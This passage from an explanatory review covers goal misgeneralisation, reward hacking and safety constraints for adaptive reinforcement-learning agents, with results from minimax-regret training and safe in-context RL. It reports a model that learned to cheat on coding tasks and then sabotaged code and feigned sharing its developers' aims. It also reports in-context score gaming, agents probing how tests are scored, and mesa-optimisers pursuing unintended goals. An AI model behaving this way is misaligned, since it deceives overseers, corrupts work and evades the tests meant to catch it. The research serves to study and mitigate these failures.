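Brown and Young tested their method on agents it had not been fitted to, measuring the distance between predicted and actual probabilities, where zero is a perfect prediction. The method scored 0.153, compared with 0.368 for predicting that every outcome is equally likely. It scored 0.151 on the agents it was fitted to, so it had not just memorised them. When the researchers fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, scoring 0.185.

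A version that considered only the last stage did clearly worse, scoring 0.207 on new agents (lower is better). A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.155, almost as well as the full method. Knowing everything these agents had trained on was therefore much more important for predicting their preferences than knowing the order.

The experiment was deliberately simple. It used mazes, one kind of network and one training algorithm, with no more than two training stages and a single run for each training history. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, which has no obvious counterpart for goals such as being helpful. The agents had no memory, so the method predicts the aim that training leaves in the weights and doesn't cover agents that can revise their aim from the rewards they receive. Brown and Young hope to extend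 it to language models, which go through many stages of training, but nobody has yet shown that it works for them.

### Choosing the levels that expose a wrong goal

If a few levels with a moved coin can correct an agent's goal, a training method could search for such levels automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training may give these levels too little weight. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 on each level by reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never reaches the optimum, so it may stop before it corrects such a small loss. If the cheese is nearly always elsewhere after training, the same agent fails nearly every time.

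Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level $\theta$ and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[G(\pi;\theta)\right].$$

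An agent that ignored the cheese would now mostly encounter levels with the cheese away from the corner, where its loss is close to 1 instead of 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes the policy can observe which level it is in, and the guarantee is slightly weaker when it can't.

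Practical versions of the regret-based methods were tested in three maze games. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agents learned the right goal only when about 10% of training levels separated it from the wrong one, or about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods needed fewer such levels. In the corner game, all of them succeeded at 1%, and some at lower rates. The best version succeeded in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the goals.

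That version used a separate program to calculate the best possible return on every level, which is rarely possible. The more realistic versions estimated this maximum from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level. The estimate worked badly in keys and chests because an agent seldom gets a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the most informative levels appeared to offer little room for improvement. With this estimate, the method that also created new levels by editing existing ones did worse than ordinary training.

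The methods also struggled when informative levels were very rare, because a program can only replay difficult levels it has already come across. When there were none, training succeeded only if the program could create them by editing ordinary levels. The reward must also be correct on those levels. Choosing AdA's training tasks by estimated regret might also have helped to correct its goals, but the adaptation tests don't measure whether it did.

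### When the training reward is wrong

In every case so far, the reward has been correct. Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward to earn it in a way its designers did not intend. For instance, a coding agent might make its tests pass without fixing the program.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) shows that reward hacking can also affect how a language model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on some of the company's real coding environments, where cheating was possible. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

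The model also began to misbehave in ways its training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work, including the code for the study itself. Because the researchers had taught it how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen otherwise.

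Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This resembles the CoinRun result, where the coin never moved during training. In both cases, training left out the situations that would have shown the difference between the intended behaviour and what the agent had learned. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the model from cheating in the first place. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, also helped. The model still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but the cheating no longer led to the other misbehaviour.

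## Does adaptation after training make agents harder to predict and control?

An agent that learns in memory may behave quite differently after a week of use than it did when developers tested it, even though nobody has changed its weights. This makes its behaviour harder to predict. But people can also influence the agent after training by clearing its memory or choosing some of what goes into it.

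### How many histories would a test have to cover?

A policy without memory responds only to what it observes at the moment, so a tester can find out what it does in a situation by putting it there and watching. An agent with memory may respond differently to the same situation depending on what happened earlier, so the tester has to recreate that history too.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step can produce one of four action-observation pairs, there are $4^n$ possible histories after $n$ steps. That is 16 after two steps, 1,048,576 after ten and about a trillion after 20. AdA makes at least 75 decisions in a single attempt.

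Tests can only sample these histories. Suppose one lifetime in 1,000 leads to harmful behaviour. The chance that it appears in none of 1,000 independent test lifetimes is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, yet 100,000 lifetimes of real use would produce about 100 cases. Running more tests would make a miss less likely, but if the behaviour starts only after 30 attempts, no number of 20-attempt tests will reveal it.

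The number of possible histories overstates how hard an adaptive agent is to test, since many histories should have the same effect on it. On an ordinary bandit, a Bayes-optimal agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm. If a tester knew that an agent kept only these counts, they could check every possible set of counts in a short game. Trained networks often don't summarise their histories this compactly. Kuo and colleagues found that RL² agents could act almost optimally without forming such a summary, so two histories that should be equivalent might still lead to different behaviour in some situations.

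*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that short tests can mislead. The researchers trained agents to steer two simulated robots, Point and Car, to a hidden goal past hidden hazards. Reaching the goal earned a reward, and touching a hazard added to a separate cost. During training, the agents' context held about 20 attempts. The researchers then froze the weights and let each agent continue for 100 attempts.

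| Robot | Attempt | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 20 | 0.642 | 1.736 |
| Point | 100 | 0.339 | 11.546 |
| Car | 20 | 0.911 | 1.445 |
| Car | 50 | 0.039 | 0.203 |
| Car | 100 | 0.045 | 2.343 |

The Car agent appeared reliable over the first 20 attempts, but by attempt 50 it earned almost no reward. The Point agent's cost rose more than sixfold, though the higher figure may often have been acceptable, since cost limits for these robots ranged from 10 to 50. The main comparisons in the same paper lasted only 15 attempts.

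The context never held more steps than in training, because the oldest steps dropped out as new ones arrived. Limiting the context was therefore not enough to keep the agents stable. They may have become unstable because the context no longer included their first attempts, which it usually contained in training.

### Could an agent get better at pursuing the wrong goal?

The Point and Car agents got worse at their task. A more serious worry is that an agent could use its experience to get better at something its developers never intended. A mesa-optimiser that could also learn in memory would get better at pursuing its own objective as it gained experience, perhaps long after the tests ended.

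Researchers have found parts of an inner learner with its own objective in different agents, but they haven't shown that any one agent has them all. The Sokoban agent plans, but in a game whose rules it had already learned. The CoinRun agents pursued the wrong goal but had no memory. Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory, but it may have followed its misleading partner out of habit, which requires no objective.

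The meta-trained bandit agents that started the dispute in 2020 learn in memory, but their behaviour doesn't show whether they search for actions that serve an objective. So the worry is based mostly on an argument about what training could produce.

### Does clearing the memory solve the problem?

If an agent stores everything it has learned since training in its memory, clearing the memory erases that learning. The weights are the same as before, so the agent should respond to a given environment just as it did on its first attempt.

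Regular resets also limit how many histories there are to test. With four possible pairs per step and a reset every ten steps, a tester could in principle check them all. Clearing the Car agent's memory after 20 attempts could prevent the collapse that followed.

But a reset also deletes what the agent has learned about dangers. Kwon and colleagues trained two agents in a grid world with hidden obstacles, one with a context of about 10 attempts and the other with about 50. They then gave both agents the longer context and tested them for 50 attempts.

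| Context in training | Return, attempt 10 | Cost, attempt 10 | Return, attempt 50 | Cost, attempt 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 attempts | 0.834 | 1.148 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
| About 50 attempts | 0.751 | 2.384 | 0.980 | 0.617 |

A reset every ten attempts would help the first agent but prevent the second from ever reaching its best and safest behaviour. Choosing a sensible reset interval therefore requires testing the particular agent over a range of lengths.

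A reset also has to clear everything the agent uses as memory. Some language-model agents write notes and programs while they work, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, and these can remain after the context is cleared. Even a complete reset doesn't undo changes the agent has made to its surroundings, such as cutting down every tree.

### Steering an agent through its inputs

People can also influence an adaptive agent by adding to its memory. AdA did better after an expert controlled its body for one attempt, and people can give a language-model agent new instructions at any time. They can't guide a fixed policy in these ways if its only input is the screen.

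This works only if training has taught the agent to use the input well, as the agent with the misleading partner showed. The same is true of instructions and rewards.

Feedback can also teach an agent to pursue the score instead of the task. Researchers found in 2024 that language models can start to exploit the way their work is scored when they receive feedback in context over repeated attempts. The weights don't change, but the context shows which earlier answers scored well, so the model can produce more like them. For example, if a grader favours long reports, a model that receives its scores may learn to pad its reports. Because this specification gaming happens during use, a check of the model's first answer could easily miss it.

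An agent under test might also go outside its assigned scope, for instance to find out how the test is scored. This alone would not show that it has a general learning procedure, because a capable model could do the same with skills it already had from training.

### Learning within a cost budget

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more systematic way to steer an agent while it adapts. In their method, SCARED, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward after every action, and the user sets a budget for the total cost of an attempt. If $G_k$ is the return of attempt $k$, $C_k$ its total cost and $\delta$ the budget, the aim is

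$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le \delta \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The limit applies from the first attempt, when the agent knows least about its surroundings. However, it restricts only the expected cost, so an agent with a budget of 5 would satisfy it by incurring no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth.

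The agent takes the budget as an input, so a user can change it without retraining. During training, SCARED raises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\mathbb{E}[C_k] - \delta\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Attempts within the budget therefore incur no penalty, and training doesn't push the agent to be more cautious than the user asked. The penalty weight $\lambda$ goes up when the most expensive attempt exceeds the budget and down when every attempt is below it.

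Moeini and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, if this process converges, it converges to the best policy that stays within the budget, but they don't prove that it will converge. Training can enforce the budget only in the environments it has available, so the agent may not stay within the budget in others.

The tests of SCARED used three kinds of environment. The first is a version of Dark Room with hidden obstacles, for example 25 on a nine-by-nine grid. Each time the agent steps on an obstacle, it incurs a cost of 1. The second uses the Point and Car robots. In the third, the simulated HalfCheetah and Ant robots have to run without exceeding a speed limit that changes from task to task.

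For the first two, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and near the edge in the tests. The probability of placing one at distance $d$ from the centre was proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Moeini and colleagues argue that this requires extrapolation, and they prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, however, they still overlap a lot. Under these formulas, roughly one in five training goals on the nine-by-nine grid would be in the outermost ring of cells, compared with three in five test goals. The agent had therefore practised finding goals at the edge, although the test layouts were unusual for it.

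In all five environments, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as it gained experience. With a larger cost budget, it took more risks and earned a higher return, and nearly all its attempts stayed within the budget.

The methods it was compared with adapted less well. Safe algorithm distillation imitates the learning histories of an algorithm that respects cost limits. In the Ant task, its costs rose and it became less successful with practice. With the Point and Car robots, it learned to increase its reward but not to reduce its costs. In the grid, its return tended to fall when the user allowed it a larger cost budget. SafeMeta, which updates its weights for each new task, increased its reward in the running tasks but didn't reduce its violations. An agent can therefore keep learning after training without learning to stay within the budget it is given.

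### Checking each action against the budget

SCARED's agent sees its budget, but nothing stops it from choosing an action that is likely to exceed it. Kwon and colleagues added a check, which they call a Q-Barrier shield. For each action $a$ it considers, the agent predicts the cost $\hat{Q}(a)$ of the rest of the attempt, using the most pessimistic of several estimates. If $B$ is the budget still left, the grid version gives the action the weight

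$$w(a) = \pi(a)\, \exp\left(-\left[\hat{Q}(a) - B\right]_+\right)$$

and chooses among the actions in proportion to their weights. Say the agent has 2 left and is equally inclined towards two actions, with predicted costs of 1 and 4. The shield leaves the first alone and multiplies the weight of the second by $e^{-2}$, which lowers its probability from 50% to 12%. The agent can still take it.

The table gives averages per attempt.

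| Environment | SCARED: return | With shield: return | SCARED: cost | With shield: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The shield made the agent safer and more successful in the first two environments. In HalfCheetah it cut the cost by 81%, but the return fell by 39%. The model used to estimate cost was least accurate there, and in about a fifth of the decisions made with budget remaining, no candidate action passed the check.

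With the Point and Car robots, the shielded agent's costs were higher than SCARED's at first. They became lower on the third attempt for Point and the second for Car. From then on, the shielded agent averaged 2.99 to SCARED's 4.0 for Point, and 2.37 to 2.95 for Car. These averages leave out the earliest attempts, when mistakes are most likely.

Kwon and colleagues also used a weaker constraint. They limited the average cost across all attempts, whereas Moeini and colleagues limited the expected cost of each attempt. With an average limit of 5, an agent could incur a cost of 23 on its first attempt and 3 on each of the next nine and still meet the constraint. The shielded agent sometimes exceeded even this weaker limit, mostly when the limit was close to zero.

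### What a low average cost can hide

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, examined how often and how badly agents exceed their budgets. They started from the failures of safe algorithm distillation. The earlier version earned negative reward in both running tasks and rarely reached the goal with the Car robot. It never incurred any cost in HalfCheetah, so it would have looked perfect there judged by cost alone.

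They trained a new version on the histories of a hand-designed teacher, which searches for the hidden task while its budget allows and then exploits what it has found. They also added A-Lag, a penalty on actions with a high predicted immediate cost. The size of the penalty changes after every attempt:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\, \frac{C_k - \delta}{B_{\max}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the change and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget a user can set. The result always stays between zero and a fixed maximum. If an attempt goes over budget, the agent is more cautious on the next. The network's weights don't change.

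Each agent below was trained three times. Return is the average over the last three attempts, and the violation rate is the share of all attempts that went over budget.

| Environment | Return: distilled | Return: A-Lag | Cost: distilled | Cost: A-Lag | Violations: distilled | Violations: A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Point | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
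| Car | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

A-Lag had a lower average cost in every environment, but it exceeded the cost limit more often in HalfCheetah. In Ant, it exceeded the limit about half as often but by about twice as much each time, so the total excess was the same. Which agent is safer depends on whether many small violations are worse than a few large ones.

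The penalty doesn't explain all of these lower costs. In Ant, the same A-Lag model had an average cost of only 3.54 with the penalty switched off, and switching it on raised the average. When Kwon and colleagues trained on fewer histories and varied the teacher's skill, A-Lag had the lower cost in only 16 of 25 comparisons. The Point results provide little evidence about safe adaptation either way, because no method tested there reached the goal in more than 35% of attempts.

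A-Lag's violations fell after the first attempt in all five environments. The penalty and the record of past attempts both start from nothing in each new deployment, so clearing the agent's memory also returns it to its first attempt, which is the riskiest.

All these methods need a measured cost for every action. Moeini and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't remove the risk from hazards that the cost leaves out, and they recommend human oversight and other safeguards alongside it.

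### When adaptation makes an agent safer

If a fixed policy's usual route crosses a hidden obstacle, it will hit the obstacle every time. With a penalty of 1 per collision, its total after 50 attempts is 50. An agent that remembers the first collision can go around the obstacle from then on, keeping its total at 1. The grid agent with the longer training context shows something like this, since its penalty fell by about three-quarters between the tenth attempt and the fiftieth. Language-model agents can recover too, as LaMer did on many of the MineSweeper boards it had failed at first.

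But an agent can learn from a mistake only after making it. If the first collision destroys the robot, memory is little help, and a cautious fixed policy may be the better choice.

Adaptation also tends to be narrow. An agent that has learned to walk only forwards and can't learn to walk backwards is unlikely to surprise anyone with a new skill. But agents can do harm without new skills, and the Point agent's costs rose in a task it had trained for. The latest language-model agents also adapt more broadly and can work out games that come without instructions, so developers can't rely on narrow adaptation to keep future agents predictable.

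Developers can, however, control how long an agent runs before its memory is cleared. If they plan to let it run for 100 attempts, they can test it for more than 100 and record its return, costs and budget violations on each one. If they can test only 20 attempts, they can clear its memory after 20.
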